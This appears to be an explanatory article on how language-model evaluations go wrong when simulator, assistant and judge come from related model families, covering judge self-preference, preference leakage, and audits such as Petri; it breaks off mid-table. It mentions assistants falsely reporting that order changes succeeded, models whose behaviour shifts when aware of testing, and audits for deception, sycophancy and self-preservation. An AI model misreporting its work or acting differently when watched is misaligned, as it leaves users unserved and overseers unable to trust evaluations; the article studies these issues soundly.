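# When One Model Family Simulates the User, Plays the Assistant and Grades the Conversation

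## The three roles and how related models can distort a score

Developers test conversational AI systems, such as customer-service agents, tutors and general chatbots, by holding conversations with them and grading the results. A fixed list of questions works badly because a user's next message depends on the system's last answer, and hiring people to talk to every new version is slow. Many developers therefore use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to both hold the conversations and grade them. The *user simulator* is a language model instructed to play the user. The *assistant* is the system under test, usually a language model too; some papers call it the agent, target or solver. The *judge* is a language model that grades the finished conversation or picks the better of two. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) describes how software teams combine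 these roles: for a few cents per transcript, a simulator talks to each candidate version and a judge scores the transcripts, then the team releases the version that scores higher.

The same model can fill all three roles. The multi-turn part of *Claw-Eval*, a benchmark by Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as both simulator and judge, and also includes it among the 14 assistants it ranks. A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share a base model, training data or training methods. When one family fills several roles, a good score may come from the assistant's quality, from its relationship to the models in the other roles, or from both.

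### A customer-service test, step by step

One task that Bodhwani and colleagues ran comes from τ²-bench, a public collection of simulated shop and airline service problems. The simulator receives a private brief with a customer's identity and goal: Yusuf Rossi, zip code 19122, wants to know how many t-shirt options the shop sells, and then wants all his pending t-shirt orders changed to purple, size S, v-neck, polyester. The assistant's own private brief contains the shop's policy and tools for looking up and changing orders, but nothing about what this customer wants. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which sets out the loop formally, treats this asymmetry as essential, since an assistant that already knew the goal could finish the task without a conversation.

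The simulator can also receive a persona, a few sentences on how to behave. Bodhwani and colleagues wrote six, including a courteous shopper, a rude one in a hurry and a haggler who contests every fee. The persona changes the simulated user's manner but not the facts of the request.

Then the two models take turns. For each user turn, the simulator gets its brief, its persona and the conversation so far, and writes one message. The assistant gets the same conversation, calls a tool if it needs one, and replies. In Rossi's case, the assistant checked the name and zip code, listed the options and reported that both modifications had gone through. The conversation ends when the simulator outputs a stop marker, which it is instructed to do once the customer has what they came for. The simulator can therefore affect success before any judge sees the transcript, because the conversation ends if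 it accepts a false claim that the task is done. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) plants such failures in simulated conversations (stopping early, accepting broken work, dropping a constraint) to test whether the usual measures of simulator quality penalise them.

The transcript then goes to the judge together with a rubric, a written account of what to reward. Bodhwani and colleagues used two. With the first, the judge received the tool calls and the customer's goal, and adherence to shop policy came first. With the second, it received only the visible messages and rated how the chat would have felt to an ordinary shopper. Rossi's conversation got 7 out of 7 on both, and a panel of three people, who also saw only the visible messages, gave it 5.5. But the assistant had left one pending order unchanged, with 12 of its 13 tool calls correct, and a check of the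 shop's database scored the conversation 0. A smooth conversation can hide a failure from human readers too, so a judge that misses one is not necessarily favouring its own model family.

### Ways of grading

A judge's score for a single transcript depends on how harsh the judge is. Having the judge choose between two transcripts avoids this, because its harshness applies to both and cancels out. But the order in which the judge sees them can bias its choice. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, so a careful evaluator runs every pair in both orders. With simulated users, the two transcripts also diverge after the assistant's first reply, because the simulator reacts to what it gets. The judge is then comparing two different conversations, and the simulated user may have been easier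 to satisfy in one of them.

Both methods rest on a model's opinion. A *verifiable reward* is a success measure that a program computes mostly without one. In the customer-service case the program holds a reference list of tool calls that solves the task. It runs them on a clean copy of the database, compares the result with the state the assistant left behind, and may also look for required phrases in the replies. (On τ²-bench's retail tasks a language model still checks a statement about the conversation, but Bodhwani and colleagues report that this changed the outcome in only 4.5% of the runs where it applied.)

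Such a check can fail because of a software error. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited the reward function of the older τ-bench and found that it resets the database to build the reference state and does not restore the assistant's version afterward. The benchmark's own runner reads the result in time, so it is unaffected. Chen's test program scored each conversation after the session had closed, so it compared the reference solution with itself. Replaying 4,320 runs correctly lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which assistant scored highest.

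A correct database check also measures only part of whether the customer was well served. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer on τ-bench. They judged 70.6% of the conversations with reward 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with reward 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Known errors in the benchmark's tasks may explain some of this disagreement. The pass-or-fail score also contributes, because it cannot distinguish a completed order from a correct refusal.

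When the models are related, the main limit of a verifiable reward is that it replaces the judge but not the user simulator. The database's final state still depends on the conversation, and the simulator writes the user's half of it.

### Three ties

Two models in an evaluation are tied when they come from the same family. Three roles allow three ties, and each can distort the score at a different point in the evaluation.

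When the simulator and assistant are related models, the simulator may phrase requests in ways the assistant handles especially well, or avoid situations in which the assistant fails. Either behavior would change the conversation itself, so regrading the same transcript with another judge would not remove the effect.

A tie between the assistant and the judge affects only the grade, after the conversation has ended. Researchers have studied this tie the most. Bodhwani and colleagues, for example, estimated that a Claude judge favoured Claude assistants by an extra 0.75 points on a 7-point scale.

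The tie between simulator and judge is easy to overlook because it does not involve the assistant. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn dialogue, requires simulator, judge and assistant to come from different families, yet uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as both simulator and main judge. The paper's justification is that the simulator's prompt contains the persona but not the grading rubric. This keeps the rubric from leaking into the user's messages, but it does not help with situations that Gemini fails both to create as a user and to notice as a grader. On its own, this tie raises or lowers all assistants' scores together, which matters much less for ranking systems than for deciding whether one is good enough to release. However, two of the 17 assistants are also Gemini models, so all three ties apply to them. The benchmark includes a rerun with a DeepSeek judge, which removes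 the two ties involving the judge but leaves the one between simulator and assistant.

Spreading the roles over several developers' models reduces how often an assistant is tested or graded by a related model, but more for some assistants than for others. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a tool for finding misbehaviour such as deception, uses the same setup, with an "auditor" model that plays the user and invents the scenario. Each assistant is tested on 181 scenarios with each of two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI grade all 362 transcripts. A Claude assistant therefore has a Claude auditor in half of its transcripts and a Claude judge for a third of its scores, while xAI's Grok 4 never has an auditor or judge from its own model family.

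### Three mechanisms

A *shared blind spot* is a fault that related models all fail to provoke, avoid or notice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a GPT judge may pass an error in GPT-written clinical text because the whole family tends to miss it. In conversations, the most likely shared blind spots are faults that no single message reveals. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. One test customer asks what is in the cart, then, in a single message, mentions a dairy allergy and asks to confirm the order anyway. A safe assistant checks the cart for dairy before confirming. If a family's models tend to treat each message by itself, its simulator will seldom bring up an allergy so late, its assistant will confirm an order that contains dairy, and its judge will grade the last reply as polite.

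The study does not show that using related models caused any misses, since a bad rubric can produce the same misses as a shared blind spot. Human reviewers found nine recurring faults in one batch of conversations, and the automatic check caught two of them. The judge had often described such problems in its notes, but its rubric had no category for them, and the pass-or-fail check ignored the rubric scores.

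Models from different families can also share blind spots. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, asked six models from four families to answer opinion surveys as people from 12 countries would, and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six. Survey answers are not dialogue, but the result suggests that a judge from a different family may still have the same blind spots as the models it grades. Using models from the same family would probably increase that overlap.

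*Shared stylistic conventions* may distort a score even when no model makes a mistake. Zhou and colleagues compared a person and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the customer returning an air purifier. Asked for a name and zip code, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273" and added that it did not remember the order number. The simulated conversation took three user turns and the human one took eight. The assistant was GPT-5.2, from the same developer, and tidy full sentences like these are presumably close to what it saw in training. A judge from the same family would then grade an exchange in which both sides write much as it does. The study compared simulators with people, and simulators from other developers were also too polite and too uniform, so it remains a conjecture that a related assistant gains more from this style than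 an unrelated one.

*Self-preference* is a judge rating its own text above what its quality warrants, and *family preference* is the same favour extended to text by other models of the judge's family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates family preference, since its judges never grade their own output. Suppose two assistants correctly refuse a late refund. One apologises, restates the request, cites the rule and offers to help with anything else, and the other cites the rule in one line. The judge gives 7 to the longer reply, which is the one it would have written itself, and 5 to the other. If customers would be equally content with either, the two-point gap is self-preference. If customers prefer the longer reply, some or all of the gap is deserved, so the grades alone can't show self-preference. Shared style may be one cause of self-preference, but style can also change how the conversation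 goes, while self-preference affects only the grade.

### The score as a sum

All of this fits into one line. For assistant *a*, simulator *u* and judge *j*,

$$\text{score}_{auj} = Q_a - U_u - J_j + P_{au} + P_{aj} + P_{uj} + P_{auj} + \varepsilon$$

Here $Q_a$ is the assistant's quality. $U_u$ and $J_j$ are the *strictness* of the simulator and the judge, meaning how much each lowers all assistants' scores equally, so they are subtracted. The $P$ terms are pairing terms, which measure how much better or worse a particular combination scores than expected from its members separately. There is one for each tie and one for all three models together. The term $\varepsilon$ is noise.

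Pairing terms can also arise between unrelated models. For example, a judge that favours long answers will give any long-winded assistant a higher score. *Circularity* is the part of the score made up of pairing terms between related models.

Judges can differ widely in strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judges with human graders on essays from ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam. On a 1,000-point scale, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human level and the harshest 189 below it. Simulators also differ. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the customer on the same retail tasks, the assistant's mean verifiable reward fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The assistant was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so GPT-5.4 may be a harder customer for every assistant ($U_u$), or Sonnet may be an easier customer for itself ($P_{au}$). Telling these apart requires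 several assistants, some related to the simulator and some not.

Similar sums are standard in educational testing, where examiners also differ in severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses one in which the log-odds of the next higher rating equal the text's quality minus the rater's severity, the difficulty of the criterion, and a threshold for that step of the scale. It has no pairing term. If every rater on a panel were related to the assistant, the data would fit such a model well, and the estimate of quality would include the family's favour.

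Anand's decomposition of 350,000 judgments includes a term for the match between system and judge. Adding test questions reduces the error from the choice of questions, but only adding judges reduces the error from the match. With one judge, more conversations therefore make a circular score more precise without making it less circular. The match term almost vanished when judges chose between two answers in both orders, so its size depends heavily on how the judges are asked. The term also covers every kind of fit between judge and system, not only whether the two are related.

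The sum is a simplification. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a judge's harshness varied with the quality of the essay, so subtracting one fixed number per judge does not always correct for it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures below are made up to show how large such effects could be. Suppose 20% of tasks can expose a fault in the assistant. For example, a customer with two pending orders asks to change both, and the assistant changes one and reports success. The fault affects the score only if the simulator triggers it by mentioning the second order and the judge then flags it. An unrelated simulator triggers 60% of such faults, and an unrelated judge flags 80% of those triggered. If the simulator and judge come from the assistant's family and share its blind spot, these rates fall to 30% and 50%. This example ignores false alarms.

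| Simulator (relative to the assistant) | Judge (relative to the assistant) | Faults caught | Measured fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated | unrelated | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% | 9.6% |
| unrelated | related | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | 6.0% |
| related | unrelated | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% | 4.8% |
| related | related | 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% | 3.0% |

The true rate is 20% in every row, so even the unrelated pair misses more than half of the faults. If two equally faulty assistants share a leaderboard and the simulator and judge are both related to only one of them, that assistant leads by 6.6 points.

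A related judge alone also hides 3.6 points and a related simulator alone hides 4.8, but together they hide 6.6, less than the sum of 8.4, because some faults the judge would have overlooked never come up in the conversation. The terms for the combination, $P_{uj}$ and $P_{auj}$, account for the 1.8-point difference.

Real evaluations may be worse than the multiplication suggests. It assumes that a fault is equally easy to flag whoever provoked it, but when a simulator thanks the assistant after a botched change, the transcript contains no complaint to alert the grader. The kind of user also affects which faults come up. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. The assistant was to blame for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with real ones, where most of the trouble began with the customer's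 ambiguity or misunderstanding. A simulator that is rarely confused does little to test how well an assistant handles confused customers.

The third row shows the result when an evaluator keeps the related simulator's transcripts and replaces only the judge with an unrelated one. The measured rate rises from 3.0% to 4.8%, still half of what an unrelated pair would have found, and nothing in the stored transcripts indicates that the other faults are missing. To test for the whole effect, an evaluator has to rerun the conversations with a different simulator. Ye and colleagues did this for *Claw-Eval*, replacing both the simulator and the judge, and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first among the three assistants they reran.

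## Establishing which models in an evaluation are related

An evaluator needs to know which models are unrelated before rerunning conversations with an unrelated simulator. This means checking more than the simulator, the assistant and the judge, because other models often write the tasks, the grading rules or the reference answers.

### Listing the models

The simplest method is to start from the published score and work backwards:

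1. Grading: the judge, any model that wrote or revised the rubric, and the source of any reference labels. If people supplied the labels, note whether they could see a model's scores while they worked.
2. Conversation: the simulator, the assistant, any model that makes up tool results, and any model that answers in the assistant's place when a safety filter intervenes.
3. Inputs: the models that wrote the personas, tasks and goals, and those that discarded implausible ones.
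4. Training: any model whose outputs went into the assistant's training data, as far as outsiders can tell.

Each entry needs a developer, an exact version and the document that names it. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry. The evaluator then compares the list with each assistant separately, because a judge may be related to one assistant but not another.

*CoReflect* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation, developed partly at Google DeepMind, in which it matters which model writes the rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Flash plays the user and grades the conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro then looks for patterns in the judge's explanations and rewrites the rubrics, and a planner uses the same findings to set harder conversations for the next round. In the third round, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.81 out of 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.68, the two highest scores among the seven models. Claude Sonnet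 4 was third with 4.65. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over the best model from another developer had grown from 0.07 points in the first round to 0.16.

Li, Feng and colleagues interpret the widening gaps between models as a sign that the rubrics got better at telling models apart. The gaps could also mean that the rubrics drifted towards what Gemini models do well, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Agreement between the judge and three human annotators rose from 0.44 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the annotators used the same rewritten rubrics, so this shows that people and Gemini apply the rubrics similarly and doesn't show that the rubrics reward the right things. The paper's list of model roles also leaves out the planner and the model that filtered out implausible pairings of persona and task, so both would be recorded as unknown.

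### Grades of kinship

The closest tie is one model filling two roles, followed by different models from the same family. A third kind of tie, training on another model's outputs, can link models from different developers. For example, a small model from one developer may have learned to answer questions by imitating another developer's large one. The loosest tie is overlap in the training data of models from different developers, for instance because both learned from the same public web pages. Nearly all large language models are probably related in this last sense, so "unrelated" means that nobody knows of a closer tie.

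A family name is only a rough guide to how similar two models are. In a study published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers generated over 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles, and even models from the same company responded very differently to many of them.

The third kind of tie is the easiest to miss. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how it can affect scores in *Preference Leakage*. Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates an assistant because the assistant learned from text written by the judge or a related model. It differs from the family preference isolated in *Who Judges Matters* because the assistant and the judge may come from different companies.

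The experiment began with Mistral-7B, a small model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers made three copies and trained each on answers to the same 30,000 prompts, written by GPT-4o for one copy, Gemini 1.5 Flash for another and LLaMA 3.3 for the third. The three "students" then answered questions from two public benchmarks, and each teacher judged them in pairs. Let $W_{ii}$ be student $i$'s win rate when its own teacher judges and $W_{ij}$ its win rate when the opponent's teacher judges. The leakage score is the average, over the two students in a pair, of

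$$\frac{W_{ii}-W_{ij}}{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}$$

If each student wins 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other, the score is 24%. That is about what the GPT-4o and Gemini students got. The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Author of the assistant's training data | Example with GPT-4o | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
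| The judge itself | GPT-4o writes the data and judges | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs | GPT-4o's student writes the data, GPT-4o judges | 19.3% or 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge | GPT-4o writes, GPT-4 Turbo judges | 8.9% |
| A distant relative of the judge | GPT-4o writes, GPT-3.5 Turbo judges | 2.8% |

The second row has two figures, one for the original prompts and one for new ones. The favour was almost as strong after an extra generation of copying, so a second-hand imitation of the judge belongs on the list too. The drop in the last two rows is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 Turbo differs from GPT-4o in ability as well as ancestry. All four rows also rest on one pair of Mistral students.

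The amount and method of training also matter. Leakage rose with the share of training data that came from the related model, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. When the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the student learned from those choices, the score was 5.2%. When the student only saw a few of the teacher's answers in its prompt, the score was slightly negative.

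Unlike the other pairs of teachers, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 had close to zero leakage between their students, whether the base model was Mistral (-0.1%) or Qwen-2.5-14B (1.7%). Perhaps GPT-4o and LLaMA write so similarly that neither judge can favour its own student over the other's. If so, a LLaMA judge would be a poor replacement for a GPT judge, despite the different developer. The experiment did not test this explanation, so an evaluator would do better to measure how often two candidate judges make the same errors.

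### What closed models hide

For a closed model, an evaluator can usually document the developer, the release date and the version requested. *CoReflect* reports dated version strings for most of its models, which is good practice.

Different product names can refer to the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), this is true of Fable and Mythos, though Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. An evaluation with Fable as the assistant and Mythos as the judge would therefore use the same model in both roles, even though it would appear to use two.

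Responses attributed to one model can also come from another. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) recounts how users thought Claude Fable 5 had become less capable, until an outside benchmark showed that a classifier was passing its hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. In that case both models were Claude. In an evaluation, such a switch means that some conversations test an unlisted model, so the evaluator should log which model answered each turn wherever the service reports it.

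Training data is the larger gap. Li, Sun and colleagues note that few pairs of teacher and student models are publicly documented, which limited their check on real leaderboards. They compared AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 model as the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. Three sizes of Vicuna, an open model that they treat as GPT-4's student, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on LMArena. The judge model itself ranked one place higher. These differences are consistent with leakage, but with so few models they are weak evidence for it.

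Asking a judge whether an answer came from a related model does not help. The teachers in the experiment identified their students' answers at roughly the rate of random guessing. A small text classifier trained on the students' answers assigned them to the right student 82.4% of the time, so the answers carry traces of the teacher. But the classifier had labelled examples from all three students, and an outsider examining a closed model without a list of possible teachers has no comparable training data.

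### A worked audit of EYT-Bench

*Enjoy Your Talk*, whose benchmark is called EYT-Bench, breaks its own rule that the three roles go to different families. Working backwards from its scores shows how much of the benchmark depends on one model:

| Ingredient | Source |
|---|---|
| Personas | Two public datasets, described as human-curated |
| The goal the user must reach | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| The user's messages | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
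| Labels for the user's intent and emotion | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| The signal to end a conversation early | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Ratings of each reply | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| The verdict on whether the user reached the goal | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The paper's limitations section acknowledges that the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, simulates the user and judges the conversations. It doesn't mention that Gemini 3.1 Pro is also one of the assistants, or that another assistant, Gemini 3 Flash, is related to it. Four more assistants are versions of Gemma, Google's family of open models, which the paper counts as a separate family. Because Google develops both families, an auditor should treat Gemma as a possible relative of Gemini until there is evidence about its training. They should also check who wrote the personas, because "human-curated" only means that people selected the records.

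Circularity seems most likely in the labels. At each turn, the simulator labels what the user is asking for, the unspoken motive behind it (one of eight, such as seeking validation) and the user's emotion. The assistant has to predict these labels, so its "accuracy" is its agreement with Gemini. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had no visible advantage. It matched the motive label in 46% of turns with one set of personas and 47% with the other, compared with 49% and 48% for GPT-5.5 and 58% and 80% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This counts against a family effect on these measures, although it doesn't show that the labels describe what a real user would want.

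The ratings are harder to assess. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro regraded a sample of the conversations, average scores fell by 11.2 points out of 100 on Empathy, 13.2 on Persona Alignment and 12.0 on Anthropomorphic Interaction, which measures how natural the assistant sounds. The researchers think DeepSeek is a stricter judge that lowers all scores by a similar amount, leaving the ranking unchanged.

The individual results do not fit that reading well. On Empathy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 61 points and Gemini 3 Flash gained 31, whereas a uniform offset would have moved both by about the same amount. The sample is also tiny, with 46 conversations according to the table and 42 according to the limitations section, or about four for each of the 11 combinations of assistant and persona set. Those few conversations cannot be typical, because Gemini 3 Flash averaged 70.6 on Empathy over all its conversations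 with that persona set, and a gain of 31 from there would exceed the maximum score.

The average drop, which the limitations section uses as an upper bound on the judge's remaining self-preference, mostly reflects a difference in strictness between judges. A better test for favouritism is whether Gemini assistants lost more than the others once the Gemini judge was removed, and they did not. The two Gemini assistants gained an average of 20 points on Empathy, while the other nine combinations lost an average of 20. The gaps on the other two ratings were smaller but in the same direction. Four conversations per combination are too few to show that Gemini is harsh on its own family, but the results do not support the suspicion that it is lenient.

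The replacement judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is also one of the assistants, as is its relative DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On Empathy, V4-Pro's score fell 17 points when it graded itself, while V4-Flash's rose 15 points with V4-Pro as judge. Replacing the judge therefore created a new relationship between judge and assistants, which would have been obvious from a list of each assistant's related models.

A pilot study with human raters cannot settle the matter either. Its five raters scored 59 turns and could see the judge's scores, which may have pulled their ratings towards the judge's. Even so, they scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 16 points lower than the Gemini judge did, the largest gap for any assistant. The paper attributes this gap to Gemini giving high scores to Claude's florid expressions of empathy, so a judge can also overrate a model from another family.

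### Developers' audits of their own models

The companies building the leading models also use models to look for misconduct such as deception, and report the results in system cards, the safety documents they publish with a release. In October 2025, Anthropic tested 14 models with the first version of Petri, and its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the lowest-risk, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.

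A tie between auditor, judge and winner is a worry here, but the results do not suggest a preference for all Claude models. Claude Opus 3 was among the worst models on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" and said that using current AI systems as auditors fundamentally limits the tests. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Petri's judges are often based on the same underlying models as those being tested and may inherit subtle biases.

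For the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept Petri 2.0's mix of developers and put newer models in the roles, according to a page of notes called *Petri*. The card also covers a much larger internal audit, which *Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same set of notes, describes as 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In that audit, an investigator model probes the new model and "a separate judge model" scores it. The judge could still be another Claude, and the mixed panel may not have been used in this audit, so readers need the model names for each audit to tell which models are related.

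The inventory can also grow over time. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a further step in the Claude Mythos 5.2 card. One model reviews the audit transcripts with tools that read the new model's internal states, and a judge then scores whether awareness of being tested shaped the new model's behaviour. The score reached the threshold for this in 43% of transcripts. Both models belong in the inventory, because an error they share with the new model could distort that figure too.

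When the auditor and the assistant are the same model, their conversation can become strange. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that two copies of Claude Opus 4 very often began to express "spiritual bliss" after enough turns. In another case, the researchers had given a model a habit that grew stronger as the conversation went on, and the auditing agent seemed to pick it up. Neither example shows that an unrelated auditor would have behaved differently, but both show how an auditor can become part of the behaviour it is testing.

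Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool stays independent of any AI company. That makes the software more neutral, but the user still chooses the models. The example command in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* uses a Claude auditor and a Claude judge to test a GPT model. If the target were also a Claude model, one family would fill all three roles.

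Testing by a competitor has a similar limit. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's public models for misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that neither company's models seemed seriously misaligned, that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, and that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. The exchange meant that another developer also examined each company's models. But Anthropic used its own automated auditing agents for its half of the work, which compared models from different developers. If those agents ran on Claude, a related model audited the Claude models in the comparison but not the OpenAI models.

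## How much judges favour their own family

A list of related models shows where favouritism could affect scores, but not by how much. Some studies found that every judge favoured its own family, others found an effect close to zero, and a few judges scored their own family more harshly than unrelated models.

### Why a raw comparison misleads

A judge that scores its own family highest may be biased, or its family may have written the best answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of the competing answers, but this alone doesn't show gross favouritism, because the eight judges together also ranked Opus first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.5 122B, from the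 Chinese company Alibaba, placed its own answers above only 30.2% of the others, but the other seven judges ranked them lower still, so Qwen was still favouring itself.

A fairer measure keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge, so a difference between verdicts can't come from the quality of the answer. It can still come from the judges' skill, because a judge that ranks its own answer higher than the others do may have detected a real strength that they missed. Ruling this out takes an outside standard such as human ratings, and the check is only as reliable as those ratings.

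### Four open-weight families judging each other

*Who Judges Matters* covers four families of open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Each family answered the same 194 open-ended prompts, which gives six pairs of answers per prompt. One judge from each family compared every pair twice, with the order swapped, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge compared text that it had written itself. An answer that won in both orders got a full win. If the two orders produced different winners, each answer got half a win.

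| Family that wrote the answers | Share of wins from its own family's judge | Average share from the other three judges | Raw gap (points) | Corrected lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 6 | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 0 | 7.6 |

The raw gap compares how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the other three, but it mostly tracks how good the answers were. The researchers estimated each family's ability from who beat whom, and the raw gap correlated with ability at r = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. So the raw gap alone doesn't show that the Qwen judge is heavily biased, even though it gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the possible wins and the other families an average of 46.0%. Nor does it show that the Yi judge is perfectly fair, although it looks that way.

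The corrected lift is the win rate of a family's answers under its own judge minus their win rate under the other judges. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time under the Qwen judge and 54.4% under the others, a lift of 7.6 points. Yi's answers won 49.7% under the Yi judge and 42.1% under the others, also a lift of 7.6 points. So the judges that looked most and least biased favoured their own families equally. The average lift over the four families was 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

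The lift did not shrink when the researchers controlled for estimated ability, answer length and similarity of style. The ability estimates come from the same four judges, though, so that control is partly circular. For an independent check, three researchers with graduate training in language technology compared 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote them. One was excluded under criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on only 266 pairs, so their verdicts are a rough standard. Adding those verdicts to the statistical model barely changed the family effect (the coefficient went from 0.370 to 0.382), which makes it unlikely that the judges were just recognising answers that people also preferred.

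The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The researchers reran the analysis in 72 ways, varying how they treated ties, where the prompts came from and how large the judges were, and got lifts from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Without the Qwen judge, the average lift fell from 6.7 to 3.7. When they repeated the test with smaller judges on about a third of the prompts, all four lifts were still positive, but those for Qwen and Llama were no longer clearly different from zero.

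The order of the answers also affects the estimate. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% of cases for the Gemma judge. Each flip counts as a tie, which pulls the lift towards zero. Among pairs where the judge chose the same answer both times, the lift was 21.1 points, but this isn't a better estimate because the subset contains many more judgments from Qwen than from Gemma.

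These effects can change who wins. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate reached a different result from a balanced panel of all four judges in 18.5% of comparisons. That difference can't all be attributed to favouritism, because panels can also disagree for other reasons. A panel consisting only of Gemma differed from the balanced one in 58.3% of comparisons, largely because Gemma tends to choose whichever answer comes first. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of results.

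All the models date from 2024 and are several generations old. The study includes no closed models, such as GPT or Claude, and no tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. It tests judges on answers to fixed prompts, not on conversations with a simulated user.

### Human scores as the yardstick

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to account for quality from the start. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models scored all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and logical correctness. Three trained people also scored each answer. Leaving out a constant, a small adjustment for each quality and random error, the researchers modelled the score from judge $j$ as

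$$\text{score} = \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,[\text{relative's answer}]$$

Here $S$ is the average human score, $\delta_j$ is the judge's leniency, and $\beta_j$ is how closely its scores follow the human ones. In the last two terms, which apply only when the condition in brackets holds, $\gamma_j$ is the bonus a judge gives its own answers and $\lambda_{F(j)}$ is the bonus it gives answers by other models in its family. The statistical model therefore estimates self-preference and family preference separately.

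The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while the older Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their human ratings warranted, especially on faithfulness (whether an answer sticks to its source material). GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

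Judges typically favoured their own family by only about 0.02, with average scores mostly between 0.90 and 1.0. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also about 0.02, so a bonus of that size could decide which of them comes out ahead.

These results held up when the researchers controlled for answer length, and when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges in a family they had removed from the data. The main weakness is the human ratings. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but most scores were high, and their agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.28 out of 1. If a judge notices a real difference in quality that the raters miss, the analysis counts it as favouritism.

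### Medical answers and conversations

Ansari and colleagues used newer models and also tested conversations. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, each played a doctor in 200 scenarios written for medical training. Mistral Small 3.1, which is unrelated to all eight, played the patient. Each of the eight models then ranked all eight conversations for a scenario, again with the models' names hidden. The main measure is how many places higher a judge ranks its own text than the other seven judges do on average. A judge's strictness doesn't affect a ranking, just as it doesn't affect a choice between two transcripts.

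| Judge | Places gained by its own single answers | Places gained by its own conversations | Own score minus other judges' score, single answers (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.89 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 0.84 | -0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.75 | +0.67 |
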